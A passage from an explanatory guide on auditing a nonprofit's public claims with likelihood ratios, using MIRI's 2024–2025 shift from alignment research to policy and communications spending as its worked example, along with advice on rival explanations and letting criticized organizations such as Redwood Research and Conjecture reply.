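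All these figures were soon out of date. At the end of 2025, MIRI had net assets of about $12.4 million, although it spent more than in 2024. It also held its first fundraiser since 2019. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the campaign raised $3,409,437, including matched donations, against a goal of $6 million. With further donations, MIRI had roughly tripled its reserves by June 2026. The three-year estimate no longer held because the 2024 deficit, on which it was based, did not continue.

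### Combining records that share a source

An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of several records, but each new ratio has to take account of the records already counted:

Combined ratio = ratio for record A × ratio for record B, given A

If B repeats A, the second ratio is 1 and B adds no evidence. MIRI's audited accounts, its tax return and ProPublica's page all use the same financial records, so their matching figures for research and outreach mainly show that the numbers were copied correctly.

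The table below tests the claim that most of MIRI's programme work in 2024 served policy and communications (including governance research). The ratios are judgements, chosen to show how much double counting matters.

| Source of evidence | Records | Ratio if counted once | Ratio if each record counts separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's books | Accounts, tax return, ProPublica | 2 | 8 |
| MIRI's descriptions of its work | Tax return, forum reply, end-of-year update | 1.5 | 3.4 |
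| Governance research | Three papers | 2 | 8 |
| All | Nine records | 6 | 216 |

If the starting odds are even, a ratio of 6 gives a probability of about 86 percent, and 216 gives more than 99 percent. The higher figure is far too confident. The three papers, for example, probably all resulted from MIRI's decision to set up a governance team, so the second and third add little to the first. MIRI's April and May statements aren't in the table because they restate the strategy and can't be evidence that MIRI carried it out.

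Even 86 percent may be too high. MIRI's managers estimated how staff divided their time, and MIRI described the work and chose which papers to name. If they wanted to appear faithful to the strategy, all three would be biased in the same direction. Payments to outside contractors and advertisers are less subject to this bias, which is another reason to trust the 2025 result more than the 2024 one.

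### The verdict

With the evidence combined, each claim gets its own verdict:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Policy and communications rank above research | Strongly supported for 2025. For 2024, probably true under the May ranking but not under the January one |
| The communications team is growing | Supported. Outreach salaries rose from $383,525 in 2023 to $1,405,632 in 2024, though the split rests on MIRI's own estimates |
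| Alignment research continues | Supported for 2024, at a much smaller scale. Open for 2025 |
| The research team is expanding | Contradicted by salaries in both years |
| Communications serves policy | Not testable from these records |

Overall, MIRI moved most of its programme spending from research to outreach within two years, broadly as it had announced, but shrank the research team it had said it was expanding. It still spent almost $1.8 million on research in 2025, so it had not abandoned research.

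The strongest rival explanation is that MIRI's alignment research was already declining. Its leaders had lost hope in their main programme by 2020. Researchers may have left for their own reasons, and the strategy may have described a decline that would have happened under any plan. This would explain the fall in research spending and the failure to expand the team, but not why outreach spending quadrupled. It therefore weakens the claim that the strategy caused the whole change, but doesn't overturn the finding that spending changed.

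Departure dates and old job advertisements could help distinguish the two explanations. If several alignment researchers left before the change of strategy and MIRI then advertised for replacements, the rival explanation would gain support. If MIRI closed the researchers' projects in 2024 and advertised only governance and communications jobs, the change of strategy would be the more likely cause. The 2025 tax return may also describe that year's research and show whether any alignment work remained.

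### Giving the organization a chance to reply

Before publishing, the auditor should send MIRI the draft, the calculations and a few questions. The most useful are how much of the 2024 research budget went to governance, whether the research team shrank by choice, and why so many employees moved to the executive pay line. MIRI could answer all three in a few sentences, and the first answer could change the verdict for 2024.

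An organization's replies are more useful when outsiders can test them later. The MIRI staff member who answered Roko said that 2024 had looked quiet largely because changing direction took a lot of work, and that the communications team was putting more effort into large projects it would announce later. A sceptic could have dismissed this as an excuse in December 2024, but the advertising, contractor and book figures for 2025 make it much more credible.

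Two critiques from 2023 show that replies from the criticized organizations can help with some kinds of allegation more than others. A group writing under the name Omega criticized Redwood Research on the EA Forum, then Conjecture, an alignment company in London. The group showed each organization a draft before publication. Its complaints about Redwood included too little research for its funding, too few senior machine-learning researchers and problems in its working culture. In the Conjecture post, the group questioned the quality of the company's research and the trustworthiness of its leadership, and included the company's response.

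Financial records can correct part of a complaint about value for money. Redwood's 2022 expenses included the cost of running Constellation, so dividing the total by the number of Redwood's papers would overstate the cost of each one. Correcting this would weaken the complaint but not refute it, since people could still disagree about whether the research was worth the remaining money. Similarly, a staff list can show how much experience Redwood's researchers had, but not how much the work required.

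Complaints about working culture or a leader's honesty are much harder to settle from outside. They often depend on private conversations, and an organization's denial is no easier to check than an anonymous accusation. An auditor should report these complaints separately from findings based on filings, so that readers don't give both the same weight.

When a reply corrects a fact, the auditor should change the text, date the change and leave the old figure visible. For example, if MIRI showed that it spent only 10 percent of its 2024 research budget on governance, the verdict for that year would have to change from "probably true" to "contradicted" under both rankings. When the organization disputes a judgement, the auditor should print its answer, in its own words, next to the finding.
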